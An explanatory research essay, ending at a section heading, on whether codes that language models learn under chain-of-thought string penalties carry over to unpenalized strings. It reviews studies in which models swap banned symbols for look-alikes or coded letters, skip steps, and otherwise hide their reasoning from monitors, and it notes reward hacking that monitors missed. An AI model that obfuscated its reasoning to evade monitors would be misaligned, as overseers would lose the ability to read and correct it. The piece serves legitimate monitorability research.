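# Do encodings learned under string penalties generalize to strings and cases that were never penalized?

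## What is a string penalty, and what can a model learn from one?

A string penalty is a deduction from a language model's reward in training each time a listed string, usually a word or a symbol, appears in its chain of thought. The chain of thought is the reasoning the model writes before its final answer. Models do better on hard problems when they write out the intermediate steps, and people can read those steps. A model that is about to cheat on a task often writes out its plan first, so developers can run a monitor, which is a program or a second model that reads the chain of thought and flags unwanted reasoning.

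A string penalty acts on a model's wording, and may or may not change the thinking behind it. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two fairly small models, of three and seven billion parameters, under such penalties. They report that the models replaced the penalized strings with others, and that in one experiment they also replaced names that had never been penalized.

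### The reward

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The model attempts a problem, a checker compares the final answer with the known one, and training makes the text that led to right answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training the company's first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this way. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning sat between the proper markers, but not on how the reasoning was worded. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. The training procedure scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then raised the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in attempts that scored above zero and lowered it in those that scored below zero.

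Researchers call these methods policy-gradient training. Skaf and colleagues used the best-known one, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO keeps training stable by limiting the size of each update, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

Another restraint, the KL penalty, works over the whole of training. The developer keeps a copy of the starting model and charges the trained model for drifting away from it. In the experiment with names, each token cost

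τ · log( π(token) / π_base(token) )

where π is the probability that the trained model gives the token in its context, π_base is the probability that the starting model gave it, and τ sets the strength of the charge. A token that both models find equally likely costs nothing. One that the trained model finds twenty times likelier than the starting model did costs about 3τ. It follows that, among replacements for a forbidden word, training should favour those that the starting model might have written anyway: an initial is cheap, a run of random consonants is dear.

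The string penalty then enters as one more term. Skaf and colleagues write the basic reward as

r = r_task − p_CoT

The first term, r_task, rewards a correct final answer, regardless of the reasoning. The second, p_CoT, grows with the number of forbidden strings in the chain of thought, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Neither term measures what the reasoning means. In the multiplication and coin-flip experiments, the penalty was 1 − e^(−kn), where n is a weighted count of forbidden strings. With k at 0.2, the value used for multiplication, one forbidden string gives a penalty of about 0.18 and ten give about 0.86. The penalty can never exceed 1, so it cannot overwhelm the reward for a correct answer. Removing the last few forbidden strings reduces the penalty most. Going from one to none lowers it by 0.18, while going from eleven to ten lowers it by only about 0.02.

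### Why a developer would penalize words

One motive is to make the reasoning presentable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without constraints on how it worded its reasoning, produced text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance. The company also scored the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmful content, but scored only the final summary for helpfulness, to interfere less with the reasoning. The language and harmfulness rewards are of the same type as p_CoT because the training procedure computes them on the reasoning itself, although they do not ban particular strings.

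OpenAI had taken the opposite course a few months earlier. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its o1 model, the company said it wanted to be able to monitor the raw chain of thought, so it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto it. It did not want to show users reasoning that lacked this training, so it hid the raw chain of thought and gave them a summary. Competitive advantage was another reason it gave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn that a developer that does show raw reasoning will come under legal and reputational pressure to make it "look safe". But they think some forms of direct supervision might make models reason in safer ways, and they ask for research on the trade-off.

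The other motive is to stop a behaviour by penalizing talk of it. If a monitor can catch a model writing that it will rig the tests, developers might deduct reward whenever the monitor fires, in the hope that the rigging stops too. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an attempt of this kind, in which cheating became rarer but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. Skaf and colleagues call the approach naive, and their threat model explains why. They consider a task on which the unwanted action scores best, so r is highest when the model keeps taking the action but stops mentioning it.

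### Six responses to a ban on "James"

Suppose the forbidden string is "James" and the model has to answer a question about a short story. James leaves a briefcase in the conference room and goes out. While he is away, Abigail moves it to the staff room. Where will James look for it? The model would ordinarily write something like, "James put the briefcase in the conference room. James then left, so James did not see Abigail move it. James will look in the conference room."

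That trace uses the name four times. With the penalty formula from the multiplication task, and a task reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it gets a reward of about 0.45. A model that wrote no reasoning and guessed between the two rooms would average 0.5, and a trace that reached the right answer without the name would get 1. The penalty thus gives the plain, readable trace the lowest reward of the three, and the model can move away from it in several ways.

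A model can give up the behaviour, which is what the developer hopes for when the banned words concern cheating. The nearest counterpart in the story is to stop working out what James believes and guess, which loses half of the task reward. How likely a model is to give up the behaviour therefore depends on how much reward the behaviour brought, and a model loses no reward by dropping something that never helped the score.

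A model can learn to avoid a string penalty by writing reasoning that it does not use to reach its answer. Skaf and colleagues call such a chain of thought vacuous, and a blank one is the simplest case. To prevent this in the multiplication and coin-flip experiments, they penalized any response of 30 tokens or fewer. In the experiment with names, the KL penalty favoured short reasoning because every extra token could add to it, so they gave a small fixed reward for each token. When they added the task score to the score for avoiding names, the model filled its reasoning with random tokens that were not names and did not attempt the question. They replaced the sum with a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both scores are reasonably high.

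A model can also move its reasoning outside the text that the penalty covers. The model in the experiment with names often planned outside the markers meant to enclose its reasoning, and so escaped the penalty until the researchers redefined the scored region. The stand-ins that Skaf and colleagues later found are therefore what their models learned after the researchers had blocked several easier ways to avoid the penalty. A developer who applied a string penalty without those precautions might well see an empty or displaced chain of thought instead.

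The model may also internalize the reasoning. It runs a pass through the whole network for each token it writes, and those passes can compute the answer even when the tokens themselves contain none of the reasoning. The visible text might be a row of dots or an unrelated remark, and the answer would still be "conference room". Korbak and colleagues give a structural reason to expect a limit here. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, information moves upward through a fixed number of layers, and a result in a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to appear in the text in some form. The story about James takes two or three steps, which a model may well manage without writing. Korbak and colleagues add that the form need not be one that people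 understand, even though models trained on human text tend by default to use words in their ordinary senses.

A stand-in is the text that a model writes in place of a penalized string. The model may learn only a fixed stand-in, such as writing "J" wherever it would have written "James". It may instead learn a general rule for names, such as cutting each to its initial, putting it in lower case, or using a nickname. In a story about James, the fixed stand-in and the general rule can produce exactly the same text.

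A stand-in can arise without any plan to evade anyone. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at the story, and 15 use "James" while one happens to abbreviate the name to "J" and also gets the answer right. That attempt scores well above the group's average, so the update makes its tokens more likely, including "J". In the next round, perhaps two attempts abbreviate. The process can stall if no successful attempt happens to use an abbreviation first, but it does not require a model that can censor its reasoning on request, which current models do poorly. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* covers tests of 13 reasoning models with instructions about their own reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or write only in lower case. Compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% among the frontier models. OpenAI finds this reassuring about models that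 might try to hide their reasoning at will. It also says that direct pressure on the chain of thought in training could still make models harder to monitor, and describes not applying such pressure to its frontier reasoning models as an ongoing commitment.

### Obfuscated, load-bearing, encoded

Skaf and colleagues define two properties that distinguish these responses. Reasoning is obfuscated when a given monitor fails to detect it. It is load-bearing when the model uses the specific tokens it has written to reach its answer. One way to test whether reasoning is load-bearing is to alter it. If someone changes the trace halfway through so that "J" left the briefcase in the staff room, and the model then answers "staff room", the model used those tokens. If the answer does not change, the model may not have used them.

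Encoded reasoning is reasoning that is both load-bearing and obfuscated. The version of the trace with "J" can be both. The original trace, with "James" in it four times, may be load-bearing but is not obfuscated, while a row of dots is obfuscated but not load-bearing. Skaf and colleagues call encoded reasoning steganographic, after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking text.

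The word "obfuscated" suggests more concealment than the definition requires. The monitor in these experiments only checks whether listed strings are present. For "James", it looks for the complete name, with or without a space, tab or line break in front of it, so "J" and "james" both pass. Any person reading the trace would know at once who was meant, but the reasoning still counts as obfuscated because obfuscation is relative to a particular monitor, and this one missed it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) similarly defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, which depends on the monitor as well as the model. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a proposed taxonomy, defines encoded reasoning by what the monitor cannot decode or detect, and includes both a chain of thought in code and extra information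 hidden in text that seems legible.

Skaf and colleagues chose string matching because it leaves no doubt about whether the model evaded the monitor, but they list its simplicity as a limitation. Getting "J" past a string match does not show that the model could evade a monitor that checks the meaning of the text.

Obfuscation does not always come from a penalty. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy fell sharply in two environments when models were trained on the task reward alone. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made the decline worse in all three environments tested. Attributing a change in a model's reasoning to p_CoT therefore requires a comparison run trained only on r_task.

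If every training story is about James, a model that has only memorized "J" for "James" gets the same reward as one that has learned to shorten every name to its initial. In a story about Sharon, whose name was never penalized, the first model would write "Sharon" and the second would write "S", even though it gains nothing by doing so. Which of these responses does a model learn from a string penalty, and does that response also appear in cases that were never penalized?

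## How can a general encoding be told apart from memorized substitutions?

A model that writes "J" for "James" may have learned a lookup table or a function. A lookup table contains stand-ins only for the penalized strings. A function, such as keeping the first letter, gives a stand-in for any string in the same class (for example, any first name), whether or not it was penalized. If the two agree on every penalized string, further training on those strings can't show which one the model has learned.

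A general encoding can be told apart from memorized substitutions by testing the model on a held-out string, one that belongs to the class but was never penalized. If "Sharon" is such a name, a model that memorized substitutions should write it about as often as it did before training, while a model that learned a general encoding should write a stand-in such as "S". Skaf and colleagues claim to have found a general encoding scheme "for all members of the class".

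Psycholinguists used the same reasoning to find out whether young children know rules of grammar. A child who says "witches" may have memorized the word, but one who is shown a drawing of an invented creature called a wug and calls two of them "wugs" must have some rule for plurals. Children go through a stage when they can form the plurals of real words but not of invented ones, which suggests that memorized pairs come before the rule. If models go through a similar stage, the result of the test will depend on how long they have been trained.

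The parallel is imperfect, because the name Sharon appears many times in a language model's training data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests models on the rules of invented languages, comes closer to the wug test. Searches of several large text collections found none of its distinctive prompts or answers, but did find a paraphrase of one of the roughly 17 instructions that make up one rule. No such search could show that initials are new to a model, because ordinary prose often uses them to refer to people. "Held-out" can therefore mean only that the string was never penalized. A function that appears after training may be one the model already used occasionally and the penalty made common.

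Memorized substitutions can also spread to names that were never penalized. An update that makes "J" likelier in a story about James also changes what the model writes in similar stories, so "Jamie" might come out as "J" even if the model has learned no general rule for names. The held-out names should therefore include some whose initials no penalized name shares. If every penalized name began with J, A or M, training never rewarded "S" as a stand-in for a name, and memorized substitutions could not easily produce it.

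### Avoiding a name and encoding it

If the trained model never writes "Sharon" in the test stories, this shows only that avoidance has generalized. The name would also be absent from a blank chain of thought, or from one that called everyone "the person". An encoding has generalized only if the model writes a stand-in that still identifies Sharon and uses it to reach its answer.

In a hypothetical story with three characters, James, Sharon and Abigail, each mention in the reasoning is equally likely to refer to any of them. Identifying the character therefore takes log2(3), or about 1.58, bits of information per mention. A stand-in for a name preserves that amount minus any uncertainty a reader still has about who is meant after seeing it.

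| What the model writes | Bits preserved per mention | Reader's chance of picking the right character |
|---|---|---|
| Initials: "J", "S", "A" | 1.58 | 1 |
| Pronouns: "he", "she" | 0.92 | 2/3 |
| "The person" for everyone | 0 | 1/3 |
| A letter drawn at random each time | 0 | 1/3 |

"He" can only be James, but "she" could be either of two characters, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. "She" occurs in two-thirds of the mentions, so pronouns preserve 1.585 − 0.667, or about 0.92 bits. The random letters look more like a code than "the person" does but preserve just as little. Initials identify the characters only when they differ, so in a story about Sharon, Simon and Sally they would preserve nothing. Skaf and colleagues list initials, neutral nouns and a single shared name among the stand-ins in their experiment with names, so whether a stand-in preserves the character's identity matters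 for interpreting their result.

The figures measure only the information in the stand-in itself, and the surrounding words can supply what it lacks. In "the person who left the room did not see the briefcase move", the full description identifies James, although "the person" alone does not. A stand-in that carries zero bits therefore does not prove that the reasoning as a whole fails to distinguish one person from another.

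A measurement of 1.58 bits also doesn't prove that anyone can use the information. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) measures information by how much it helps a particular reader with a task. A message in French may contain a lot of information in the ordinary mathematical sense and still be useless to readers who know only English. A reader's gain is the best score it can reach on the task with the message minus the best score it can reach without it. The paper defines the steganographic gap as the difference in gain between a reader that knows the encoding scheme and one of similar ability that does not.

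Suppose a trained model that replaces names with initials answers 95% of questions correctly with its reasoning and 50% without it, a gain of 45 percentage points. A similar model that was never trained with the penalty reads the same traces, can easily infer that "S" means Sharon, and also gains 45 points. The steganographic gap, which is the difference between the two gains, is then zero. If the trained model instead replaced names using a private codebook, the second model might gain only 5 points, and the gap would be 40 points. A general encoding therefore need not be secret. Initials can count as encoded reasoning under the definition Skaf and colleagues use, when the monitor only matches strings, and still show no steganographic gap.

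### From a new story to deployment

Held-out strings are one of several kinds of case that the penalty never covered. In rough order of distance from training, they are:

1. A new problem with the same strings, such as a different story about James. The lookup table and the function both give "J". If "James" came back, the model would have learned little more than particular traces.
2. A new string of the same class, such as "Sharon". The lookup table leaves the name as it is and the function gives "S".
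3. A part of the response that the penalty did not cover, such as the final answer when only the chain of thought was scored. "J will look in the conference room" could come from either, provided that what the model learned does not depend on where in the response it is writing.
4. A new class of strings, such as cities after training on first names. A function for first names has no bearing on "Paris". Only a broader rule, perhaps one that shortens any proper noun, would give "P".
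5. A new task, such as sorting email after training on stories. Here the question is whether the habit depends on the kind of prompt that accompanied the penalty.
6. Deployment, with no penalty at all.

Later cases in this ordering are not necessarily better evidence that the model learned a function. A lookup table can also persist into deployment. The penalty acts on the model's weights during training and never appears in its input, so when the developer removes it, nothing in a story about James indicates that the full name is no longer penalized. Deployment comes last because much else changes with it, including the prompts and the tasks. A model that still writes "J" for "James" a year after release shows that the habit lasts but doesn't show how general it is. A new string is the nearest case that distinguishes a function from a lookup table, and later cases help show how widely the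 function applies only if they also involve strings outside the penalized list.

### Controls

A convincing test first needs the comparison run without the penalty, on the same stories and for the same number of steps. This run should keep every other term of the reward, because a term that depends on length could favour short names by itself. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the starting model abbreviates held-out names in 5% of traces, the model trained without the penalty in 20%, and the model trained with it in 60%. The penalty then accounts for 40 points of the rise, but if we compared only with the starting model, we would attribute 55 points to it.

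The test stories should contain only held-out names, because language models readily continue patterns already in the text. If a story included both James, a name from training, and Sharon, a held-out name, a model that had only memorized substitutions would write "J" for James and might then write "S" for Sharon to match. That trace would look like evidence of a general encoding. Skaf and colleagues write that their test set "included additional names", which does not by itself rule out such mixed stories.

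Labellers also have to judge whether a trace contains a stand-in and whom it identifies. For example, "she" might be a stand-in for "Sharon" or just the pronoun any writer would have used there. A labeller who knows that a trace came from the penalized model, and hopes to find a code, may judge it differently from one who does not. The labellers should therefore work blind, on traces from all the models in random order, with the rule for pronouns fixed beforehand. They could also name the character behind each stand-in, and the experimenter could compare their accuracy with the one in three expected from guessing. Skaf and colleagues labelled their traces by hand and describe no blinding.

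None of this shows that the model uses its stand-ins. To show that, an experimenter has to change a stand-in partway through the trace, for example by replacing "S saw the briefcase move" with "A saw the briefcase move". If the model uses the letter, it should then answer a question about where Sharon will look as if only Abigail had seen the move. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports this type of intervention on multiplication. Replacing an intermediate result with a random number often changed the later steps and the final answer to match.

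A change to a wrong answer predicted in advance is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because a strange token can disrupt a model whether or not the original token carried information. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, count only changes to the predicted answer. Their problems are chains of two to six lookups among invented entities, and each intervention has one wrong answer that should follow from it. They either edited the written step or left the text alone and replaced the network's internal activations at that step with those from a run in which the step had come out differently. In a four-billion-parameter model, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and replacing the activations did so in 76.9%, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations at a random position. The gap between the two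 methods was largest on the shortest problems, possibly because a model can reread the edited text and follow it even if its own computation would have bypassed that step. They advise treating the results of text editing as upper bounds, though their evidence comes from two small models of one family on artificial problems.

The questions must also be hard enough that the model needs its written reasoning. The two-room question about James's briefcase is too easy. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted single steps in the reasoning of three models and had them continue from there. How far the error spread depended on how hard the task was for the model. It spread less in a model with reasoning-specific reinforcement learning, which appeared to correct itself more often. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues,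 2026) used three tasks on which a small model scored between 15% and 18% without a chain of thought and above 90% with one.

Even on hard questions, some reasoning steps don't affect the answer, so the experimenter should make matching alterations elsewhere in the trace for comparison. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), replacing the tokens of steps that had already looked dispensable with tokens from another problem lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, a drop indistinguishable from chance variation. Doing the same to neighbouring steps lowered it by 2 points. Both effects are too small to detect in a test on a few dozen stories.

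Liu and colleagues offer a cheaper set of interventions on the whole chain of thought. They remove it, paraphrase it, or replace it with reasoning about an unrelated problem, and record how far the probability of the original answer falls. For removal the score is

(log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

where p is the probability of the answer with the chain of thought and p′ the probability without it. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives about 0.88, and no fall gives zero. Encoded reasoning should suffer under all three interventions. Internalized reasoning should suffer only from removal, since any text of the right length gives the network the same room to compute. The scores mostly followed this pattern in models that they had deliberately trained to reason in each way, although the effect of paraphrasing tended to fade late in training.

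Their encoded models used a fixed codebook, however, and paraphrasing would probably do little harm to reasoning that uses initials. A paraphraser might turn "S went out" into "S left the room", which keeps the initial, or restore "Sharon", which makes the sentence clearer. The reasoning would then look healthy on this measure even though a string-matching monitor would miss every name in it. Testing whether the model uses the initials requires the narrower intervention of swapping one character's initial for another's. Skaf and colleagues ran an intervention with controls on their coin-flip task, but not on the stories with names.

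## What do models learn when one or two symbols are banned?

In two tasks, coin flips and multiplication, Skaf and colleagues penalized the few symbols that a model would ordinarily use to work out the answer. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, with PPO on both tasks. They did not ask the model to use a code in either task, so any substitute for the penalized symbols had to result from the reward.

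### Multiplication signs and misspelled words

To multiply 23 by 47, the model might write "23 * 40 = 920, 23 * 7 = 161, 920 + 161 = 1081". Skaf and colleagues first banned the asterisk, and the model learned to write multiplication another way. They then banned more strings and trained again, and each time the model switched to another near-synonym or look-alike symbol. They eventually used a list of about 70 banned strings, which they got by asking ChatGPT for synonyms. After training against that list, the model used "∗", the mathematical asterisk operator. It looks almost the same as the keyboard asterisk but has a different character code, so the string-matching monitor didn't detect it.

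This escalation shows how hard it is to list every way of writing an operation. It is much weaker evidence that the model learned something general about evading bans, because each run penalized every string on the list at the time. In a run that ends with "∗", the model ended up using one string that wasn't on the list. The starting model had presumably seen plenty of mathematical text with several signs for multiplication, so some of its attempts would have used an unlisted sign by chance, and training could then make that sign common.

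The reasoning also barely depends on the symbol. Every asterisk in the example means the same thing, so a reader who knows that the problem is a multiplication learns nothing from it. The later steps depend on the numbers 920 and 161, which the model was free to write. It could have left a blank in place of each asterisk and still added the two products correctly. The multiplication runs are therefore good evidence that a penalty changes notation, but poor evidence that a model can reason in a code.

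The same researchers saw a similar result in a quick experiment with a logic task, in which the model chains together statements about imaginary creatures. When they banned "tumpus" and its plural, the model wrote "tumpsus" instead. In one trace it reasons that Polly is a tumpsus, that each tumpsus is a rompus and that rompuses are straight, so Polly must be straight. Here the word does carry information, since the argument fails if the reader can't tell a tumpus from a rompus. But any reader will take "tumpsus" for a typo and follow the argument easily.

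### What each replacement is worth

The penalty levels off as banned strings accumulate, so occasionally varying the notation in a long trace reduces it very little. A model that replaces a symbol everywhere gets most of the benefit from the last few replacements.

Skaf and colleagues set k, which controls how steeply the penalty rises, at 0.2 for multiplication but 0.075 for coin flips. The difference matters because a model can guess a coin flip and get an average reward of 0.5, so reasoning with banned words has to earn more than that, as in the story about James. The table gives the reward for a correct answer under each setting, counting every banned string at full weight.

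| Banned strings in the trace | Reward with k = 0.2 | Reward with k = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

A trace that names the side of the coin after each of six instructions contains at least six banned strings. Under the multiplication setting it would earn 0.30, which is less than guessing would earn. Under the coin-flip setting it earns 0.64, so the model has an incentive to keep reasoning in plain words until it happens to find a substitute for the banned strings. The harsher setting is less risky for multiplication because the answers are nearly impossible to guess.

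### Heads and tails become letters

Each coin-flip problem describes a coin and a series of instructions to turn it over or leave it alone, and the task is to determine which side ends up on top. The model's ordinary reasoning is a list with one entry per instruction, such as "Flip 1: Heads, Flip 2: Tails". The banned strings were "Heads", "Tails", "H" and "T".

The researchers introduced the ban in two stages, first on the whole words and later, at a lower weight, on the single letters. Early in training the model wrote long responses that used both letters often, and a full penalty then could have taught it to shorten its reasoning to almost nothing. Once it had learned to write a compact list, it had fewer letters to replace.

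In the successful runs, the model replaced the banned letters with other letters. In several runs, it wrote S for heads and D for tails. It used R and L in one run, and P and D in another. In one run, it used characters that look like H and T but have different codes, the same trick as the mathematical asterisk.

Unlike the multiplication sign, these letters carry the content of the reasoning. If heads and tails are equally likely at a step, the letter supplies one bit, which is all the model needs to remember to process the next instruction. Suppose the coin starts on heads and the instructions are flip, leave, flip. A model that uses R for heads and L for tails writes L, L, R and answers "heads". A reader who doesn't know which letter stands for which side can't tell from the list alone whether the answer is heads or tails, but a few solved examples would show which letter is which.

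S and D may simply abbreviate "same" and "different", as in "the same side as at the start". If every coin starts on heads, S always coincides with heads and D with tails, so the abbreviations look like an arbitrary code. A string-matching monitor would still miss them, but a language model reading the trace might well work out what they mean. Starting some coins on tails would test this explanation. For those coins, S should mark tails if it means "same" and heads if it means "heads".

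The answer would also affect what we expect in new cases. A model that has started writing "same" and "different" could use those words for a light switch or a door without having learned to disguise anything. R and L are harder to explain as abbreviations, because "right" and "left", though a familiar pair of opposites, have no obvious connection to the sides of a coin.

### Did the model use the letters?

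Skaf and colleagues tested whether a trained model relied on the letters in its code, which included R for heads and L for tails. They wrote the beginning of the model's response themselves, a technique called prefilling, and let the model continue from there. They measured its accuracy on 320 prompts under each condition.

| Text inserted at the start of the reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
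| "- Flip 1:" | 98% |
| "- Flip 1: R" | 56% |
| "- Flip 1: L" | 55% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The second row is a control. It shows that choosing the model's first words for it does not reduce accuracy, so the drop comes from the letter.

These figures are close to what we would expect if the model treats the inserted letter as true. Suppose the coin shows heads after the first instruction in half of the problems. A fixed R is then correct in half of them, and the model should score its usual 98% there. In the other half, the first entry is wrong. Every later instruction either turns the coin over or leaves it, so a model that makes no further mistakes will have the wrong side at every step and give the wrong answer. The model should be right in only about 2% of these problems, when a second error cancels the first. The average over all the problems is 50%. Scores of 55% and 56%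 fit a model that follows the inserted letter nearly nine times in ten and otherwise recovers the true side.

However, the model would also score about 50% if the unexpected letter confused it so much that it guessed on every problem. Splitting the problems by whether the inserted letter was correct would distinguish the two explanations. A model that follows the letter should score about 98% when the letter is correct and close to zero when it is wrong, while a confused model should score about 50% in both cases. The researchers read some of the traces, and the model appeared to continue from the inserted letter as though it were correct. This impression favours the explanation that the model follows the letter, but the researchers did not measure how often it does so.

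The model may not have needed the letters. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, point out that the task only requires tracking whether the number of flips so far is odd or even, which a transformer can compute internally without writing any intermediate steps. Inserting an error tests whether the model follows the written trace or its internal computation when the two disagree, and this model mostly followed the trace. The test doesn't measure how well the model would have done without a trace, and on a problem with so few steps it might have done quite well.

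Even so, the coin-flip code is more plausibly encoded reasoning than anything in the multiplication runs, because the monitor did not detect it and changing one letter changed the outcome.

### How hard the code was to find

With their final settings, Skaf and colleagues trained the coin-flip model three times, each with a different random seed. Only one run learned to answer correctly while avoiding the penalty. Three runs are too few to estimate a success rate, since one success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to about 90%. But the other two runs failed even though the researchers had chosen these settings, after earlier failures, to make a code easier to find.

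Training stalls when none of the model's attempts happens to contain a stand-in for a banned symbol. On such a narrow task, the model soon becomes nearly certain of every token it writes, and after that its attempts hardly differ from one another. In some runs the reward stopped rising while the model was writing lists such as "Flip 1: H, Flip 2: T", even though changing a single H to almost any other letter would have reduced the penalty.

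The first step toward a code also brings little reward. With a list of six letters at full weight and k at 0.075, replacing one of the letters cuts the penalty by about 0.05, and by less if the letters have a reduced weight. A model that writes an S among its H's and T's before it has learned to read that S as heads may lose track of the coin. If the change lowers accuracy by more than five percentage points, the total reward falls. The large reward comes only when the model makes the replacement throughout and reads its own letters correctly. That would explain why, in the runs that converged, the reward often stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply.

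To keep the attempts varied, the researchers raised the weight of a term that rewards unpredictable output from 0.001 to 0.02, with a cap to keep the text coherent. They also started from a model already trained to follow instructions. They did not test how much each measure contributed.

Two further experiments suggest that exploration was the main obstacle. When the prompt told the model to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, it learned quickly in every run. In the other experiment, the researchers left out this instruction and mixed ready-made solutions into the training batches. Training converged sooner when the share of these solutions was larger. The model could evidently use a code once it had one, but had trouble finding the first example. A few quick runs with a seven-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

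Later work with a larger model had similar results. Schulz and colleagues asked a model with 35 billion parameters to devise its own code for the same kind of problem and to reason in it. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, another copy of the model could recover 98% of the intermediate values from the coded text. When the text also had to pass for an innocent answer to an unrelated question, recovery stayed below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are little evidence of how often a model would start to use a code unprompted, since the instructions asked for one. But they do suggest that finding no code in three short runs is weak evidence that none would emerge in a developer's much longer training run, because the model makes many more attempts there and one lucky attempt may be enough for it to start learning a code.

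The multiplication runs had no comparable trouble. Ordinary text contains many ways to write a multiplication, and the model could produce one by chance without changing how it reasoned, but no common convention uses S or R to mean heads. A ban therefore seems most likely to produce a stand-in when ordinary text already contains one, and such a stand-in will usually be easy for people to read.

### When a monitor reads for meaning

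A string-matching monitor is unusually easy to satisfy by replacing the banned strings with others. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* tests a more demanding monitor. One language model had to solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044. A second, the monitor, read the first model's chain of thought and predicted whether its final answer would be right. The first model earned reward for answering correctly and also for making the monitor predict that its answer would be wrong.

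Encoded reasoning would have been the best strategy for the three-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained. The model needed a chain of thought to solve the equations, and it would have earned both rewards if it had written its steps in a code that it could read but the monitor could not. The researchers encouraged it in the prompt to use a variety of languages, hoping that this would lead it to a code. It did use other languages, but the monitor could generally read them.

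The model instead learned to leave steps out and do part of the calculation internally, where it often made mistakes. Trained on the task reward alone, it had solved nearly all of the equations, using about 150 tokens each. When training also rewarded fooling the monitor, the model's responses shrank to about 100 tokens and the monitor rejected almost all of them, while accuracy fell to around 60%. Given 59p + 2 = 3896, the model described 59 groups of items with two left over, wrote out no arithmetic, and answered 66, which is correct.

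The researchers then added a third reward to discourage such omissions. For each attempt it is based on

log π(o | z, x) − log[ average over k of π(o | z_k, x) ]

where x is the equation, o the answer, z the chain of thought that preceded it, and the z_k are the chains of thought from all the attempts at the same equation. The value is high when an answer is much likelier after its own reasoning than after the reasoning in the other attempts. Because the trained model supplies the probabilities, a private code counts as informative as long as the model itself can use it. This reward therefore works against omission but not against encoding.

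Five runs with all three rewards had three different outcomes. In one, the model gave up on fooling the monitor and wrote out nearly every step, in about 400 tokens, with almost perfect accuracy. In three, it partly succeeded at both fooling the monitor and answering correctly. One of these runs wrote a square root where the solution called for division by 95, but still gave the correct answer. The paper calls this weak steganography, on the grounds that the model ignores the mistake and the monitor does not. The trace could equally be a misleading account of a calculation done inside the network, since it never states the result of the subtraction before the division.

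The fifth run fooled the monitor consistently and scored highest by far on the third reward, but it failed at most of the equations. For this run, the researchers had told the monitor to tolerate incomplete reasoning, which removed the benefit of skipping steps. In the printed example, the model responds to 93u − 100 = 8735 with a passage in Korean about the cost of travelling between cities, followed by the correct answer, 95. The passage repeats the numbers in the equation but contains no intermediate result, so this example alone can't show that the model calculated in the text. The high score on the third reward can't show this either, because a wrong answer can earn that reward as easily as a right one if the model's reasoning makes it predictable.

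Unlike the smaller model, a seven-billion-parameter version fooled the monitor almost completely while keeping a high task reward. Telling the monitor to tolerate missing steps slowed the larger model down, but it still fooled the monitor in about 90% of cases by the end of training. When the researchers then added the third reward, the monitor became accurate again in nearly all cases. The same change to the monitor's instructions that preceded the strange Korean passages in the small model thus led the larger one to write honest reasoning. With only one run of one model and three of the other, it is hard to say how much of this difference is due to size.

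Together with the coin-flip runs, these results suggest that a model's response to a penalty depends heavily on what the monitor can detect. Swapping one symbol for another gets past a monitor that checks for a list of strings. A monitor that follows the argument can usually interpret the new symbol, so dropping steps becomes the easier way to avoid detection. How many steps a model can drop depends on how much of the problem it can solve without writing.

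### No string left to test

None of these experiments can show whether the model learned a lookup table or a function, because none of them left a member of the banned class unpenalized. In the coin experiment, the penalty covered both sides. In the multiplication runs, the model could use any string missing from the list without penalty, so writing "∗" let it escape the ban. This doesn't show whether the model would also have disguised a plus sign that nobody had penalized.

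The logic task accidentally comes closest to testing whether the encoding generalizes. "Rompus" belongs to the same family of invented words as "tumpus" but carried no penalty, and in the trace about Polly the model spells "rompus" correctly while misspelling "tumpus". The model may have learned a substitution for only that one word, but this isn't a clean test because "rompus" also appeared in the training problems. The model earned full reward there for traces that spelled it normally, which could have taught it to treat the two words differently. A word that never appeared in training would be a better test, as would a larger class, such as first names, where an experimenter could penalize some members and hold out others.

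## Do the encodings carry over to names that were never penalized?

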